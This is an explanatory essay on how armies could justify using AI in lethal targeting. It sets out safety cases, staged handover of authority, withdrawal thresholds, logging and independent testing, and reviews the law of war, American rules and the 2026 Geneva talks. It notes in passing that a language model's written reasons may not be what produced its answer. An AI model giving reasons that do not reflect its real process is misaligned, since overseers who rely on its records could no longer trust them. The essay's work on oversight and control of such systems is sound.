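| Confidence that it is sound, before the test | After 1,000 cases without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 43% |
| 50% | 87% |
| 90% | 98% |

A sceptic still doubts that the AI is free of the flaw after a test that leaves an optimist nearly certain. But if the flaw would cause only 1 failure in 2,000 cases, the test raises even the optimist's confidence only from 90 to 93 percent. For rare flaws, almost all of the confidence therefore has to come from something other than the test.

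Engineers can gain some confidence in a conventional program by reading it, proving parts of it correct and limiting what it can do. They combine this evidence with test results in a safety case. A language model has no comparable program to read, and research on its inner workings has so far explained how models answer simple questions about made-up characters. A good record from an earlier model helps a little if the new one has similar training. Limits on what the machine can do help much more. A machine that can only advise a guard to signal again might delay a farmer or distract the guard, but it can't shoot anyone, even if it has rare or strange faults.

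## What besides test scores is needed, and what do current rules demand?

Testing a machine on 3,000 drivers can't rule out a fault that appears once in 100,000, so an army also needs reasons to think that such faults are unlikely or would do little harm. Engineers set out those reasons in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in stated conditions. Britain has required one for every offshore oil platform since the 1990s, after explosions and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

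The writer divides one broad claim into smaller ones, until each is narrow enough for a test, a calculation or an inspection to support it. The writer must also include the evidence against each claim. A critic can then point to the weakest step instead of arguing about whether the system is safe in general.

A safety case can also be worthless. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case missed the main dangers, partly because it was based on the assumption that a plane with a 30-year record was safe anyway. An army could easily assume the same about its guards.

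### Drones over open sea

Navies have for decades let ships' guns fire at incoming threats without waiting for a sailor. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) gives the example of the American Phalanx, a radar-guided gun in service since 1980, which can find, assess, track and fire at a threat without operator input. The table uses invented figures to sketch a safety case for a gun that fires at incoming drones in this way, beside an attempt to write one for a machine that may shoot drivers.

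| | Drones over open sea | Drivers at a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The gun fires on fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the harmless aircraft that come within range | The machine shoots fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the harmless drivers who arrive |
| Operating limits | Far from coasts and air routes; only when the captain expects an attack; only at small, unidentified objects closing on the ship | The checkpoint, during its opening hours |
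| Evidence | Radar recordings of 30,000 harmless flights, with the gun disconnected; live firing at target drones | Silent running on real traffic; actors who play attackers |
| Counter-evidence | Accidents with similar guns; enemy drones that imitate friendly signals | Tricks that testers have found, and any they have missed |
| Monitoring | A radar recording of every shot, and a check on what it hit | A search of the car, if enough of it is left |
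| Stop conditions | A failed identification receiver, or any shot at something friendly | Any wrongful shooting, or a sudden change in the traffic |

The operating limits make the biggest difference. At sea they exclude almost everything harmless, so a small object that flies at the ship within those limits is probably attacking it. A mistaken shot will usually destroy a drone with nobody on board, which makes *H* tiny in the earlier formula. The gun also doesn't have to judge intent, because a drone diving at a warship is a threat whatever its operator intends.

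Guns like this have still caused serious accidents. In 1991 the Phalanx on the frigate USS *Jarrett* fired at a cloud of metal strips that the battleship *Missouri* had released to confuse enemy missiles, and some of the rounds hit the *Missouri*. In 1996, during an exercise, a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American plane instead of the target it was towing, though the crew survived. In both accidents friendly forces were close to the target, so a careful navy would also block automatic fire whenever a friendly ship or crewed aircraft is near the line of fire.

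The checkpoint can't have such a limit, because harmless people are supposed to drive through it. The claim is also much too weak, because an army with 1,000 checkpoints and 100 harmless drivers a day at each could meet it and still shoot almost ten harmless people every day. The evidence about attackers comes from actors playing them, and monitoring may never reveal what a dead driver intended. The stop conditions work best, because a guard can take over if he hasn't lost his skills while the machine did his job.

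### Handing over authority in stages

An army that can't convincingly justify letting a machine shoot may be able to justify a more limited use. It could start by running the machine at a checkpoint without showing anyone there its estimates. The machine's mistakes would then harm nobody, and random searches would show how often the machine and the guard are each right.

If the machine does well, it can start giving advice. The guard should enter his own estimate before he sees the machine's, so the army can tell whether he agreed with it or gave in to it. To measure whether guards make fewer mistakes with the advice, the army should also withhold it on randomly chosen shifts, much as the Dane County court did with risk scores in randomly chosen cases.

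After that, the machine could have limited authority to take easily reversed actions, such as switching on a second signal, lowering a barrier or sending a car to be searched. An unnecessary search might delay a driver by ten minutes, so an error rate far too high for shooting could be acceptable here.

Success at one stage is limited evidence that a machine will succeed at the next. A machine that is good at choosing cars to search has not shown that it would hold fire when a driver reaches for his papers. But commanders will feel pressure to move to the next stage, especially if the army has already reduced the number of guards.

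The army should therefore decide in advance when to withdraw the machine's authority. Suppose it let the machine send cars to be searched on evidence that it wrongly picks 1 harmless driver in 1,000. At 100 harmless drivers a day, that is about three errors a month. If the army withdraws the authority after eight such errors in one month, a machine that is working as expected will reach the limit by bad luck about once in seven years. A machine whose error rate has tripled has a 68 percent chance of reaching it in the first month and a 90 percent chance within two. The limit has to be in writing before the machine starts work, because a commander who has come to depend on the machine may find reasons not to count the eighth error.

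Waiting for eight errors would be indefensible if the errors were killings. After one wrongful shooting, the army should suspend every copy of the model until investigators know whether the others have the same fault. Missed attackers need a different check, because the army may never hear about them. It could regularly send through actors posing as attackers, and withdraw the machine if it misses more than an agreed number.

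### Records, outside testers and names

All of this requires records. For every driver, including those the machine let through, the army needs to record what the sensors detected, which version of the model was running, the model's estimate, its threshold for acting, what the guard saw and did, and what any search found. A language model can also write down its reasons, but these may not be what produced its answer.

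Someone independent has to run the tests, since the developer wants to sell the system and the commander may already want to use it. Leading AI companies now set most of their own safety standards. Their tests for whether a model is safe enough to sell do not cover international law or military decision support, according to *Testing the Limits*, by Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University. They argue that testers should evaluate the model together with its data, its interface, its operators, their commanders and the speed at which they work. A model that does well on a fixed set of questions may do much worse when people have seconds to deal with each of its thousands of answers.

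Testers can take some scenarios from the *Field manual multi-domain scenario catalogue* (2026) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute. It describes realistic uses of autonomous weapons in the air, on land and at sea, with legal questions about each.

Each part of the safety case also needs a named person responsible for it. One officer might be responsible for the age of the data, another for the threshold and a third for the decision to deploy, and somebody on duty must have the power to stop the system. If one person had been named as responsible for the outdated database entry for the school in Minab, that person would have had a clear duty to correct it, although the correction still might not have been made.

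### What the law of war requires

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) describes this as one of the few rules of international humanitarian law that also apply in peacetime. The United States has not ratified the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

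Article 36 does not specify a test or an error rate, and states don't have to publish their reviews. It is also unclear how much decision-support software the article covers, or when a system that keeps learning needs a new review. GCSP's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* looks for answers in reviews of cyber weapons, which can also change after a state has adopted them.

A second duty applies to each attack. Article 57 of the Protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, divides this into four tasks: gathering information, assessing how reliable it is, deciding whether the target falls into a lawful category, and confirming that the person or object about to be hit is the one that the attacker checked. For example, besides establishing that rocket launchers are lawful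 targets, somebody or something must verify that a particular vehicle is a rocket launcher and not a lorry.

An attacker who did everything feasible and was still wrong has not broken the duty. States disagree on how certain the attacker must be. Norway's military manual allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful. France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty, while the United States asks for a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. On the most dangerous road in the earlier example, two suspicious cues put the chance of an attack at 59 percent. That would meet Norway's standard but would hardly count as reasonable certainty. However, different rules apply to a guard who fires in self-defence.

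Sari thinks the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on the danger of misidentifying the target, so it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold. This is similar to the ratio of *H* to *A* in the checkpoint formula.

How well a machine can verify a target depends partly on what it looks for. Israel's Harpy circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives onto it. It recognises the radar by its signal, which is also what places the radar in a category of lawful targets. Sari contrasts the Harpy with a weapon modelled on Israel's SPICE-250 guided bomb, which is trained to recognise certain military vehicles by their appearance. That weapon relies on visual features that usually go with such vehicles, so it is only as reliable as that connection. A machine at a checkpoint would be less able to verify its target than either weapon, because nothing it can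 see defines an attacker. Ignoring a checkpoint's signal, for example, is only more common among attackers than among other drivers.

The ICRC holds that people must make the legal judgement before they activate the weapon. Sari objects that at that moment there is no particular target to judge. He argues that the ICRC's position, taken strictly, would make every autonomous weapon unlawful, which the ICRC itself does not accept. His objection is serious for a weapon that searches a large area for several kinds of vehicle. It matters less for the ship's gun, because a captain with good grounds to think that only enemy drones can meet the gun's conditions has more or less judged each target in advance.

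Sari concludes that an army may delegate all four tasks if the machine can verify targets to the required certainty and its military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. Judging whether civilian harm would be excessive must also wait until there is a specific target. A person can make that judgement, or the designers can program the weapon to hold fire whenever civilians are near. The second option suits the open sea, but at a busy checkpoint the weapon would effectively never fire.

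International tribunals ask whether an attacker could reasonably have believed, given the information available at the time, that the target was lawful. For a machine, the question becomes whether a reasonable commander would accept the confidence level at which it fires.

None of these rules explicitly requires a measured error rate for a machine or a guard. But Sari also says that, other things being equal, people must do a task themselves if they can feasibly do it with more confidence than the machine. Nobody can apply that condition properly without knowing how often each is right. A commander who had years to test a machine and never did could hardly call his reliance on it reasonable. However, courts judge commanders on the information they had, which gives an army some incentive not to collect any.

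### The American rules

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve each target. The weapons must be tested realistically, and most new ones need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive exempts supervised systems from this approval if they defend a crewed ship or base against sudden or massed attacks and target objects, not people. The gun in the safety case would probably be exempt.

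The Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy in force in the summer of 2026 dated from January 2023. In July, Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law. Systems would have to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control, and record the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would also ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but it still urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026).

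These provisions match much of what a safety case needs, but they do not set an error rate. They require the Pentagon's independent test office to make sure systems work as expected in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries". The committee would be giving that office more work while the administration's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds.

The Pentagon has also cut the staff who work on avoiding civilian deaths. Shoker and Dorsey report that its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from about 40 people to nine during 2025. The Pentagon says an AI assistant cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97 percent in an Army exercise, but Shoker and Dorsey point out that this doesn't show the work became more accurate.

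Pete Hegseth wants a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating the commander and 1 October for the first operational capability. The command, which Congress must authorise, is meant to build and sustain unmanned systems quickly and cheaply. None of the milestones Vincent describes concerns testing.

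### The talks in Geneva

International rules are further off. In November the 128 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary weapons, met to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. They decide by consensus, so opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked a mandate to negotiate one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Instead, government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

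The United States favoured voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. They had wanted 25 days of negotiations and a finished draft in 2027, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called the compromise a significant step forward, while the ICRC regretted it.

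The experts already have a detailed draft, which would prohibit weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit as the law requires. It would also call for human judgement and control, and require tests in realistic and varied conditions to ensure that the weapons identify and select targets with adequate reliability. The draft elements that the ICRC describes include no figure for "adequate".

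The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two additions. One would ban autonomous weapons that target people, partly because they might hit someone who is surrendering. The other would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and missiles. A civilian bus, by contrast, can become a lawful target while it carries troops, but it may be full of civilians again by the time the weapon strikes.

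The ship's gun could meet both conditions if the drones it fires at are military ones. The first condition would outlaw a machine that shoots drivers, however few mistakes it made. The ICRC therefore distinguishes between the two machines in much the same way as their safety cases do, though its objections are moral as well as practical. The disadvantage is that a ban would still apply if a machine someday judged drivers much better than guards do.

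Presidents Trump and Xi also discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that this agreement appeared in no written statement. Even a written agreement in those terms would leave open how much involvement is enough, since an officer who spends 20 seconds on each target would count as involved.

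### Should proof come before deployment?

Shoker and Dorsey think the argument over fully autonomous weapons, including Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, distracts from the decision-support systems already in use. They want states to prove before deployment that these systems can operate within the law, rather than leave others to find evidence of harm afterwards. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war with Iran, and the monitoring group Airwars documented nearly 1,700 civilian deaths there in the first 40 days.

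Those figures don't show whether AI made the war more or less deadly for civilians, because nobody knows how many would have died without it. But people who say AI protects civilians can't show that it does, either. Since they are asking to use it, it seems fair to expect them to produce the evidence.

The main argument against waiting is that delay also leads to deaths. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated that allowing driverless cars on the road once they were 10 percent safer than human drivers could, over decades, save hundreds of thousands more lives than waiting until they were nearly perfect. A navy would have a similar problem if drones hit its ships while it spent three years perfecting its safety case. But Kalra and Groves assumed that the cars were already safer, so their argument supports deploying a system before it is perfect more strongly than deploying it before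 there is evidence that it is safer.

Suppose a new system has a 70 percent chance of saving 20 lives a year and a 30 percent chance of having a hidden fault, shared by every copy, that would cause 60 extra deaths a year. Using it during a one-year trial would save 14 lives on average but cause 18 deaths, so the army should wait, even though the system will probably help. But if good monitoring would expose the fault within three months, the expected deaths fall to about 5, and the army should use the system at once. Whether delay leads to more deaths depends partly on how quickly the army would notice a mistake and stop using the system.

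Proof before deployment also can't mean certainty, and Shoker and Dorsey would ask for something armies have never asked of guards. A staged approach avoids much of the conflict, because the AI can start running silently right away while the guards keep working and the evidence comes in.

How much proof is needed can also depend on the consequences of a mistake. Shoker and Dorsey note that when technology makes more precautions feasible, the law may expect an advanced military to take them. Software that only flags possibly outdated targets for an analyst could go into service after a short trial, because a false alarm would waste only a little of the analyst's time.
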